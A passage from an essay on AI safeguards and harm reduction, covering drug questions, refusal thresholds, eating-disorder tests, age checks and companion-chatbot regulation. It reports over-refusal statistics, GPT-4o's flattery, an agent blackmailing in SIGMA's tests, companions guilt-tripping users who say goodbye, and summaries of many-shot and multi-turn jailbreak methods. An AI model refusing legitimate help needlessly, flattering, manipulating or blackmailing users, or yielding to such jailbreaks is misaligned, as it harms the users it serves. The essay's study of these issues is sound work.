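In *Zeroing in on xylazine*, people who use drugs described searching Google, Reddit and Quora for information about xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers mix into opioids. They wanted to know why it causes wounds and whether they could overdose on it, and they looked for stories from people with similar experiences. No one had refused to answer them first, so we can't infer from the study how many refused users would do the same.

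Other sources of information are not always worse than a chatbot. *Questions on Medicines, Alcohol, and Illicit Drug Interactions* covers 197 interaction questions from AddictionLink, a Finnish online information service. Most were about combining a medicine with alcohol or another intoxicant. A user who leaves ChatGPT for a careful service like this may lower his risk. But after the OxyContin pill changed, many users switched to heroin. Refusing a question could lead to either result, and which is more common probably depends on what a search engine shows the user first.

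Developers can find out what refused users do next more easily than anyone else, because they know whom they have refused. A company could add an optional question to some refusals, asking what the person will do now, and follow up a few days later with those who agree. Many people would ignore it, especially those who want no record of their drug use, but even a rough figure would be useful. If safeguards halve the harm per user and permission adds 25 per cent to the number of users, permission does less harm once more than 62.5 per cent of refused users go ahead anyway. For drug questions, nobody knows whether the real share is above or below that.

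## How well safeguards in AI assistants work

Whether permission does less harm than refusal also depends on *h*ₛ, the average harm per user under safeguards. A developer can keep *h*ₛ low only if its assistant follows the rules and recognises which people and requests need extra care.

### What developers' rules say about risk to the user

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. Its five values include minimising harm and facilitating human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains the latter as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. These two values conflict when an adult wants help with something that could hurt him.

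*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". According to the passage, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, for instance before sending an angry email. But it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the model should warn people who are about to do something foolish and then let them do it. An angry email is a mild example, and a model needs more guidance when the user's decision could be fatal to the user.

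The version of 27 October 2025 was more specific. In it, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer questions about information that is both useful and dangerous with neutral facts, and to leave out detailed steps and calculations that could "amplify the risk of harm". The rule covered anything that could harm people, even if the user endangered only himself. The assistant could tell the man with two drugs that the combination can stop his breathing. It is less clear whether it could tell him how many hours to leave between them, since that calculation might lower his risk. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

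In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI says it wants models to follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result, because "we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". But it also lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, favours the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user. Users can also switch off some safeguards. For example, someone discussing a personal struggle can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, and Claude should agree unless it sees signs of risk.

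xAI, which makes the Grok models, is more permissive. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 left people free to use Grok as they saw fit if they obeyed the law, acted safely and did not harm anyone. It did forbid critical harm to human life, including the user's own. That policy mainly governs what customers do, so it gives much less guidance than the other two documents on how the model should answer them.

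### From written rules to trained behaviour

A rule affects users only once training has changed the model's answers. In the simplest kind of safety training, people label requests as acceptable or unacceptable, and the model learns to answer the acceptable ones and refuse the rest. This method works poorly for drug questions because a frightened user and a reckless one may ask the same question in the same words.

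Later methods train the model on the written rules themselves, and *SIGMA* compares two such methods. In Constitutional AI, the model answers a question, criticises its answer against the rules and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten version. In deliberative alignment, the model reads the rules and reasons about the relevant sections before it answers. The developer then trains it to produce the same reasoning and answer without being shown the rules.

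Safe-completion training rewards helpfulness multiplied by safety. Suppose a full answer about two drugs, with amounts, scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.3 for safety, so its reward is 0.27. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1. An explanation of the danger and the warning signs might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety, for a reward of 0.57, so training pushes the model towards the explanation.

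Yuan and colleagues compared models trained for safe completion with models trained either to comply or to refuse, using both OpenAI's released models and controlled experiments. The safe-completion models were substantially more helpful and also safer, especially on dual-use questions. Their unsafe answers also tended to be less dangerous, which is particularly important for harm reduction because total harm depends on the severity of failures as well as their number. But OpenAI was testing its own models, and it scored what the models wrote, not what people did after reading it.

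*SIGMA* offers evidence from outside the large AI companies' own products. Researchers at Apple and Johns Hopkins University had an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, write its own training problems from a set of rules partly adapted from *Claude's Constitution*. The problems came in pairs that differed in one fact that changed the right response, such as whether someone had authorised an action. After training, the model's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 22.6 to 14.8 out of 100. Its over-refusal rate barely changed. The model refused three of 250 safe questions (1.2 per cent) before training and two or four (0.8 or 1.6 per cent) afterwards, depending on the training method.

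The general rules alone were not enough. When the researchers rewarded the model only for following them, without a checklist written for each problem, its harm score rose to 26.7. Their test also covered harmful tasks that an assistant carries out with software tools, which are very different from advising someone about his own drug use.

Published rules can therefore be a poor guide to what a model does. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, the model Sam Nelson used, excessively flattering, although the Model Spec prohibited flattery. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models follow the Spec, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls a "north star". That term suits a goal, but users need to know how far the model still is from meeting it.

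### Refusing more often and judging better

An assistant can mishandle a risky request by helping when it should refuse or by refusing when it should help. A developer can make one of these mistakes less common by making the model more or less willing to refuse, but the other then becomes more common. To reduce both, the developer has to make the model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

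Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures these two changes separately. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes about 1.28. A higher *d*′ means the model discriminates better. *c* is the threshold for refusing, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

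A model that refuses 90 per cent of unsafe requests and 10 per cent of safe ones has a *d*′ of 2.56. If the developer lowers the threshold until the model refuses 97 per cent of unsafe requests, it will also refuse about 25 per cent of safe ones. If the developer instead raises *d*′ to 3.29, the model can refuse 95 per cent of unsafe requests and only 5 per cent of safe ones.

The best threshold for refusing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly refusing a curious person's question about explosives usually does them very little harm, but wrongly refusing a man who asks about two drugs may leave him in more danger than before he asked. A developer that sets one threshold for both subjects will therefore get at least one of them wrong.

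A business that builds on another company's model usually changes the model's behaviour with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested what such prompts change by giving 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, which told the model to prioritise answering, refusing, asking for clarification and so on. Each kind had a vague form, an explicit form, and a third form that also told the model what to do when unsure.

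The prompts mainly changed the models' threshold for refusing (*c*). All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29 per cent of the variation in *c* that other factors left unexplained, but only 8 per cent of such variation in discrimination (*d*′). The choice of model accounted for 91 per cent of such variation in *d*′.

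More detailed instructions had much the same effect. Average *c* fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with the most detailed ones, while *d*′ went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A model with these average values would refuse 75 per cent of unsafe requests and 4.6 per cent of safe ones under a vague prompt, compared with 80 per cent and 5.8 per cent under a detailed one. That may be worthwhile for some subjects, but a longer prompt about drugs may not make an assistant better at telling safe drug questions from unsafe ones.

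Gupta and Tanwisuth's scoring counts any answer other than a refusal as a failure to refuse. A safe completion of a dangerous request would therefore lower a model's *d*′, even if it was the best possible answer. When they sorted answers into six types, system prompts with instructions to help safely raised the share of such answers from 2.8 to 6.8 per cent, and those with instructions to seek clarification raised the share of clarifying answers from 32 to 47 per cent. System prompts can therefore produce some of the responses a harm reducer wants, though when they occur still depends on the model.

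The results are much more reliable for open models than for the leading commercial ones. The refusal analysis used 850 requests for each of ten open models, but only 28 to 30 each for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because of the expense. A small AI model classified most of the answers. A person who checked 105 of the commercial models' answers agreed with its classification on 69 per cent of them, and most of the disagreements were about what counted as safe help.

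### Requests for diet advice

Eating disorders show how hard it can be to tell safe requests from dangerous ones, because a question that is ordinary from one person may be dangerous from another. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, built 11,712 test prompts, each combining a statement about the user with a request. The statement might be neutral ("I want to eat well"), disclose an eating disorder, or make a possibly misleading claim, such as that a doctor had approved the question. The request might be ordinary or might ask for something restrictive, such as a day's meals of no more than 1,000 calories.

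They gave the prompts to three small open models from 2024. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused completely.

| Statement and request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement, ordinary request | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral statement, restrictive request | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky statement, ordinary request | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky statement, restrictive request | 70% | 83% | 97% |

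Refusals often depended more on what users said about themselves than on what they asked for. Gemma refused 94 per cent of ordinary requests that came with a risky statement, such as when a person with anorexia asked whether she could eat butter. It refused only 2 per cent of restrictive requests from people who had said nothing worrying. When users did make a risky statement, it refused restrictive requests less often than ordinary ones.

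Refusing to answer people who disclose an illness gives them a reason to hide it. A woman who says she has anorexia may get no answer to a question about butter, but if she leaves that out, she can probably get a 1,000-calorie meal plan. Wording also affected the models in less predictable ways. Qwen complied much more often when the user claimed professional authority, and users seemed to get less protection when they named a less familiar eating disorder.

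An eating-disorder clinician on the research team rated 268 of the answers. She judged every full refusal safe. But when a restrictive request followed a neutral statement, she judged 15 of the 21 answers from each model unsafe. Even when an ordinary request came with a neutral statement, she judged 4 per cent of the advice from Qwen and about 30 per cent of the advice from the other two models unsafe. Such answers often included what the researchers call *food noise*, language about calories, restriction and "healthy" foods that can add to a person's intrusive thoughts about eating.

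Partial refusals also misled people in some cases. The model would begin with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist, then give the diet advice anyway. Such a warning makes the answer look more careful but doesn't make the diet less dangerous. The pharmacy-law essay raised a similar objection to incomplete warnings about medicines.

These findings support refusing restrictive meal plans more often, but not refusing every food question from someone who has been ill. A refusal can be safe in the clinician's sense, meaning it contains no harmful advice, and still leave a woman who is trying to recover without an answer about butter. Pucci and colleagues report that clinicians want a balance of empathy and safety, and don't regard refusal as sufficient. The test also used invented prompts and models far weaker than the leading assistants of late 2026, so its percentages are weak evidence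 of how those assistants behave. Newer models still have to rely on what the user tells them about whether she is ill.

### Long conversations

Most safety tests use one message and one answer, but the people at greatest risk may talk to an assistant for months. In August 2025, OpenAI said its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules.

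Part of the problem is that heavy users receive more answers. Suppose each answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of being seriously unsafe, however long the conversation has lasted. The chance of at least one such answer is about 1 per cent over 10 answers and about 63 per cent over 1,000. A developer could therefore see many more failures among its heaviest users even if its safeguards never weakened.

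There is evidence that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. A model bases each answer on the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so one lapse can make the next more likely. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. A handful of these exchanges had little effect, but with up to 256, the models often complied with a harmful request at the end of the prompt.

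People can also get past a model's safeguards by persisting, without tricks of this kind. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that human testers who attacked protected models over several messages succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, against defences that had stopped all but a few per cent of automated single-message attacks. A man who keeps returning to the same question about his drugs may not be trying to break the safeguards, as these testers were, but he too rewords it, adds reassuring details and builds on earlier answers.

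Developers have made some progress. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations about mental health. The result is encouraging because the test was deliberately hard, but OpenAI designed and ran it. *SIGMA* also found that training on single messages improved behaviour in tasks with many steps. The share of cases in which the model blackmailed someone or took a similarly unethical action fell from 79.1 to 3.8 per cent. But those tasks involved an AI agent managing email, so they can't show how a model would behave after a year of conversation with a lonely person.

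A developer could also have a separate system check each new answer, rather than relying on the model to check itself. This system would not see the friendly conversation that came before, so it could block an answer that states an amount of Xanax whatever the user had said earlier. It would miss dangers that show only in the history, such as a man asking about larger doses every week. A second check could look for that pattern across the whole conversation, but it would intrude more on his privacy.

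### Checking a user's age

Some safeguards depend on the user's age, but every method of age assurance either requires users to share something private or makes many mistakes.

The simplest age check asks for a date of birth, which a child can invent. A document check compares a passport or driving licence with a photograph of the user's face. It is much more accurate, but it excludes adults without documents and creates a record that someone can steal. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a company that handled its customer support. Some users had sent those documents to appeal decisions about their age.

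A company can keep less information if an outside service checks the user's identity document and tells the company only that the user is over 18. The user then has to trust the outside service instead. Suitable cryptography can keep that service from learning which site the user is visiting, which matters a lot to someone who wants to ask about drugs.

Facial age estimation uses a photograph or short video and needs no document, but it can't reliably tell 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds because they look so similar. Suppose the estimates are right on average and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years. If the limit is an estimated age of 18, about 37 per cent of people who are exactly 17 will pass as adults. Raising the limit to an estimated 25 cuts that to under half a per cent, but then 84 per cent of people who are exactly 22 fail and have to show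 a document. Accuracy also varies between groups, and 2024 tests by the US standards agency NIST found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

OpenAI mainly uses *age prediction*, which it introduced across ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, when they are active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, they get the version for minors, and an adult can correct the mistake with a selfie or an identity document. Most adults therefore never have to show a document, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minors.

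Press reports say that the system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If that error rate applied to all of them, 12 million minors a week would get the adult version. Cutting the error rate to 3 per cent would still leave 3 million.

The true number could be higher or lower. Some minors give their real age, so OpenAI doesn't have to predict it. The error rate also likely varies with age, since a 17-year-old's habits probably look more adult than a 13-year-old's. If most of the mistakes involve people a few months short of 18, they matter less than one would expect from the total.

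OpenAI could catch more minors by treating more doubtful users as children, but this would not make the system better at telling minors from adults. Suppose that 900 million adults use ChatGPT each week and the system misclassifies 5 per cent of them as minors. Then 45 million adults would get the version for minors, along with 88 million actual minors. Under the signal detection model, if OpenAI lowered the threshold for classifying users as minors until it missed only 2 per cent of minors, it would also misclassify about 22 per cent of adults, or 200 million people. Many of them would then have to send in a selfie or a document, which would largely remove the privacy advantage of age prediction.

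### ChatGPT for Teens

If OpenAI correctly identifies a user as a minor, that user gets ChatGPT for Teens, a version with tighter limits that the company introduced in August 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI also clarified the Model Spec's principles on how its models should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

The protection can fail in two places, because the company may take a teenager for an adult or the teen version may itself give an unsafe answer. If *m* is the share of minors it misclassifies and *q* is the share of the others whom the teen version fails, the total share without adequate protection is

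*m* + (1 − *m*) × *q*

With 12 per cent of minors misclassified as adults (*m*) and the teen version failing to protect an assumed 5 per cent of the rest (*q*), about 16 per cent of minors lack protection. Making the teen version perfect would reduce this only to 12 per cent, whereas cutting misclassification to 3 per cent would reduce it to about 8 per cent. Tests that start from an account registered to a teenager measure only *q*, so they don't cover minors who never reach the teen version.

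The formula counts the adult version as no protection, which is too harsh for drug questions because an adult version that gives careful safe completions would still warn a 16-year-old that two drugs are dangerous together. A teen version that refused to discuss drugs could leave him worse off if he already had the drugs. Separate versions for adults and minors also don't protect people who have just turned 18. Sam Nelson was 18 when he asked his first question about kratom, so a perfect age check would have given him the adult version.

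## Companion chatbots

Age checks can keep teenagers away from AI partners, but developers still have to decide whether to offer them to adults. To do so, they need to know how companions affect users. Most studies have followed users for days or weeks, while an adult who wants a chatbot as a partner may hope to keep it for years.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) counts a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. The first comparison bears on whether to prohibit companions, and the second on which safeguards to require. A companion that cheers up a lonely man but makes him feel guilty for seeing his friends might be better for him than no companion but worse than one that didn't make him feel guilty.

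### Effects on loneliness and distress

Short experiments tend to find that companion chatbots help users. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The companion continued to reduce loneliness over a week of use. But people can feel less lonely after a conversation and still be just as lonely overall.

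In a trial published in 2026, Ruo-Ning Li and other psychologists had about 300 new university students spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot, or keeping a short daily journal. Students who texted another student became less lonely, while those who texted the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal. However, new students live among thousands of possible friends, an alternative to a chatbot that a housebound person may not have.

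The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither the voice nor the kind of conversation had a clear effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or compulsive use. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

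Observational studies report more distress. Do and colleagues cite a quasi-experiment that several of them helped conduct. It compared Reddit users who took up AI companions with similar users who didn't. The companion users' posts came to show more signs of loneliness and suicidal thinking, though users interviewed by the researchers also described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations. Matching people on their earlier posts can't rule out the possibility that a recent breakup or job loss both upset them and led them to a companion.

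Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between users. Yutong Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 Character.AI users. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and those who did reported lower well-being. Yet Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, point out that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and that companions often supplement human relationships. A developer therefore can't identify the users at risk by loneliness alone.

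An average can hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a companion chatbot lowers loneliness by one point for nine users in ten and raises it by nine points for the tenth. The average change in a trial would be zero, but refusal would deny nine people a small benefit and unrestricted access would badly hurt one. Averages can also hide rare benefits. When Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, about 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are self-reports from a survey with no comparison group, but a policy based only on average loneliness would not account for any such benefit.

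The amount of use probably also matters because three hours every night has to come out of sleep, work or time with other people, while ten minutes on a bus displaces very little. Heavy use may also be a symptom of a problem that began elsewhere. In either case, heavy use can help a developer find people who need support, but a cap on hours will help them only if the hours are part of the cause.

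### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companions try to stop users from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found that roughly two in five received manipulative replies. The chatbot might make the user feel guilty, hint that they were about to miss something, or ignore the goodbye. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies led to up to 14 times as much further activity as neutral ones. People mostly stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, so companies would be wrong to treat the extra time as proof of satisfaction.

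The guilt can last after users close the app. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt ashamed of deleting or neglecting a companion. One stopped talking to his for about a day after realising that he could not make sure it would "go on" without him. Unlike a human friend, a chatbot has no life outside the conversation, and the relationship has no natural end. Some companions make the guilt worse by saying that they are hurt by the user's absence or afraid of it.

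A developer can remove manipulative farewell messages without refusing anyone a companion. One of the six apps in the farewell study produced none, so companies can evidently build companions without them.

### When a company takes the companion away

A company can also hurt people by withdrawing a companion they already have. Do and colleagues identified 30 disruptions to companions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 cases the company removed a companion, a model or the whole service. Seven limited how much people could talk or how much of their history they could keep, five narrowed what they could talk about, and four changed the underlying model. Two ended one way of reaching the companion, such as an iPhone app, and one removed a single feature.

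Safety or compliance was a reason for 15 of the 30 disruptions, although that category includes copyright claims and app store rules. Commercial reasons contributed to 11 and product development to five (one disruption had two reasons). Efforts to protect users are therefore among the most common causes of this kind of loss.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority took action against Replika, and the company removed its chatbot's erotic role-play feature without warning. Users could still talk to the same named companion, but many felt that it had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues found signs of mourning and worse mental health among these users. The following month, Replika restored the feature for people who had joined before February, which let them continue their relationships. It did not offer the feature to new users.

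OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it did so without warning and reversed the decision within a day. In February 2026 it retired the model after about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that can still be a very large number of people. ChatGPT remained available both times, but Do and colleagues class the removal as a withdrawal because users lost the particular model they recognised as their companion.

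### How much distress follows

To measure the reaction, Do and colleagues used 19 disruptions that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, from 90 days before each disruption to 14 days after it. Software labelled each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal expression, and scored the language of grief. In simplified form, their model is

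expected level on day *t* = baseline + *b* × *t* + controls + *D* × (*θ* + *ψ* × *t*)

*D* is 0 before the disruption and 1 from the day it begins. *θ* is the immediate jump, and *ψ* is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The controls come from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, and account for wider changes in mood or in talk about technology. The model estimates all 19 disruptions together, so each helps inform the estimates for the others.

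| Sign of distress | Immediate change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |

The emotional intensity of grief language also rose, by about a quarter of its usual variation, though the interval for this estimate includes zero too. Do and colleagues kept results whose direction was probably right, which is a looser standard than excluding zero. They found no clear average jump in depression or loneliness. The changes are modest in absolute terms. If 2 per cent of posts on a forum normally contain suicidal expression, an 11.5 per cent rise in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2 per cent.

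Some disruptions were much worse than this average. When a company took away something that people relied on to continue the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a factor about 1.46 times as large as after a milder change (interval 1.10 to 1.91). For loneliness, the ratio was 1.35. Grief language was also more positive after these disruptions, perhaps because people were writing fond tributes.

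Practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model, seems to have reduced the loneliness that followed disruptions. Companies offered such help in only eight of the 30 disruptions. Where they offered none, the jump in loneliness was about 1.49 times as large, with an interval from 1.07 to 2.08. That gap then shrank by nearly 4 per cent a day, a rate at which it would close in about ten days, perhaps because people recovered or because the unhappiest stopped posting.

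The evidence on advance notice is weaker. Poor communication had no clear effect on the immediate reaction, though signs of depression rose about 1.4 per cent a day faster after disruptions that companies explained badly. The Reddit model covers only 19 disruptions, so it can't reliably separate the effect of notice from other differences between them. In a separate experiment that Do and colleagues cite, a warning before an immersive AI conversation ended reduced people's sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached.

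Posts on a forum also can't show that any particular person became ill. The most attached users are the most likely to write there, and a disruption may bring in angry newcomers who change the average without anyone's mood changing. A classifier trained on forums about suicide could mistake grief over a "dead" companion for suicidal thinking. Do and colleagues included a disruption only if users lost access completely or visibly objected, so their list may leave out changes that went smoothly. As with other studies of such forums, people who were better off without a companion had little reason to post. The study gives good reason to withdraw companions gently, but it can't show whether a particular companion should stay available.

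### A ban for teenagers and its aftermath

Character.AI came under intense legal pressure after one of its users died by suicide at 14. In October 2025 the company said that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its companions by late November. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed their access, while adults kept theirs. A soft paternalist can accept this more easily than a ban for adults, but some of the teenagers still found the loss very distressing.

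The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The timing doesn't show that losing its teenage users caused the bankruptcy. The filing put adults at risk of losing their companions too, for reasons unrelated to their welfare. Users of Moxie, a companion robot for children aged five to ten, faced a similar risk when its maker ran out of money. The maker released OpenMoxie, software that keeps the robot's basic functions working. A failing company may not have the staff or funds to do even that, so it is worth planning a gentle ending while the business is healthy.

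### What China's rules forbid

China's restrictions took effect on 15 July 2026, and the country's largest AI apps removed far more than the rules prohibited. Tencent's Yuanbao had withdrawn its custom characters on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut theirs down on 15 July, with less than two weeks' notice. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, though many of these users had never made a companion. Some of the characters imitated dead relatives. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman, Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and never got to say goodbye.

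China's rules on AI companions bar companies from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors, but no article bans an AI partner for an adult. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation of the rules, shows that the duties fall on companies that provide companions. Article 14 contains the ban for minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other kinds of emotional companion. Many people nonetheless came away believing that China had outlawed AI romance. Hutchinson's *China bans romantic relationships with AI companions* (2026) makes that claim in its headline, and its summary adds that the laws forbid users to have such relationships. Sixth Tone's headline, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, is accurate.

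Two other articles do restrict what companies may offer adults. Article 8 forbids a provider to pander to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. On the most natural reading, a breach requires both the dependence and the damage, although Just Security treats the damage as a separate offence. Article 10 says a service's goals may not include replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or making them dependent. A loving companion that leaves a woman's friendships intact seems lawful. The rules don't define when affection becomes inducement, so its maker would still have to judge that.

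This vagueness may explain why the largest companies removed their companions altogether. The maximum fine, even when someone's life or health has suffered, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is tiny for a business of ByteDance's size. But regulators can also order a company to stop the service. According to Just Security, the three leading companies all removed custom characters and kept their general assistants, while smaller apps kept operating.

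Users argued about whether the companies had any choice. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89 posts on the Chinese social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users blamed the regulators. Others suspected a commercial motive, because ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. Maoxiang and its rivals survived, so the rules did not end AI companionship. This doesn't prove that Doubao could have kept its characters, because the apps had different purposes and safeguards.

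Fu also reports a suspicion that the government wants women to give up AI boyfriends and have more babies. If that were the real aim, the rules would not be paternalism in Dworkin's sense, because they would serve the state's interest in births rather than the women's own good. But the text of the rules points to other concerns, and even encourages the use of AI companions for elderly people.

Doubao let users view and save their chat histories for three months after the shutdown, while Qwen told users that access would end with the service. The rules require providers to let people copy their conversations and to warn them before closing, but set no minimum notice period and no format that another app could read. Many users on RedNote found that a saved history did not bring their companion back. A new app might store the old conversations but not draw on them, or use the same endearments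 in an unfamiliar way. One woman felt that she had lost her lover a second time, and another person had no computer on which to rebuild a companion.

Yuan and colleagues chose their posts for variety, so the study can't show how common any of these reactions was. Just over a quarter of the selected posts had also disappeared before the researchers could collect the discussions. Many of the alternatives that users proposed resemble harm reduction measures: stronger protection for minors, time reminders, longer notice, full exports and read-only access to old conversations. Some users were willing to verify their identity or pay to keep their companions.

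Both Character.AI and the Chinese government aimed to protect minors. Character.AI's ban applied only to minors and was phased in, whereas Chinese companies responded to the government's ban on virtual partners by also removing companions for adults, whom it did not cover. Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary in favour of the Chinese ban, complains that the youth modes on companion apps had often been a formality because nobody had to prove their age. A company that can't tell which users are minors may withdraw a feature from everyone, so ordinary errors in age checks can extend a rule meant for children to adults.

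### Blocks, relationship rules and accountability

Fraser and colleagues sort companion laws into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" bar certain people or certain content. Relationship rules govern how the chatbot treats the user over time. Accountability rules require the company to assess risks, report them or answer for harm. Most laws mix the three in very different proportions.

| Law | Blocks | Relationship rules | Accountability rules |
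|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Limits on suicide content; no sexually explicit material for minors | Disclosure that it is AI; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Injured users can sue |
| New York, S3008 | Detection of suicidal thoughts and referral to crisis services | Reminders every three hours that it is AI | State can seek penalties |
| Australia, online safety code | Age checks or content limits, depending on risk | Very few | Risk assessments; fines up to A$49.9 million |
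| China, Interim Measures | No virtual partners or relatives for minors | No inducing dependence; two-hour reminders; easy exit | Safety assessments; small fines; suspension of service |

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would bar minors from using companion chatbots. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 include rules on how chatbots relate to users. These rules cover reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it, but they protect only minors, not adults.

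Reminders that a chatbot is a machine are easy to add but probably do little. Fraser and colleagues observe that most users already know this and become attached anyway. A reminder about time addresses a more plausible problem, and China requires one after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) suggests that this requirement covers only people who show signs of dependence, but Article 18 of the rules applies it to everyone and adds a separate, more prominent warning for those who seem dependent.

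Article 19 is more useful. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. That would rule out most of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Regulators can also check compliance by saying goodbye to a chatbot and reading its reply, which is far easier than deciding whether an affectionate companion has made someone dependent.

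The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. California exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so its law appears to cover ChatGPT. New York exempts products designed and marketed primarily for such purposes, so it is less clear whether its law covers ChatGPT. A narrow definition would miss people who start using a chatbot for help with something like a job application and come to see it as a partner.

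Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI's own policy addresses relationships most fully, because it requires models to respect users' ties to other people and to respond to signs of emotional reliance. But nobody outside the company can enforce it. They would add a general legal duty of care, which could cover harms legislators have not foreseen. China's experience suggests that when a duty is broad and its limits are unclear, a cautious company may drop companions altogether, causing its users the loss that the duty was meant to prevent.

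### A harm-reduction policy for companions

A developer that permits companion chatbots could start by not designing them to encourage dependence. The chatbot would let users end a conversation without pressing them to stay, never claim to suffer while they were away, and never act jealous of their friends. The developer would also stop rewarding its staff and models for longer sessions. The chatbot could still be affectionate and remember past conversations, since adults may reasonably want this, but users should know from the start that the company can change or close the service.

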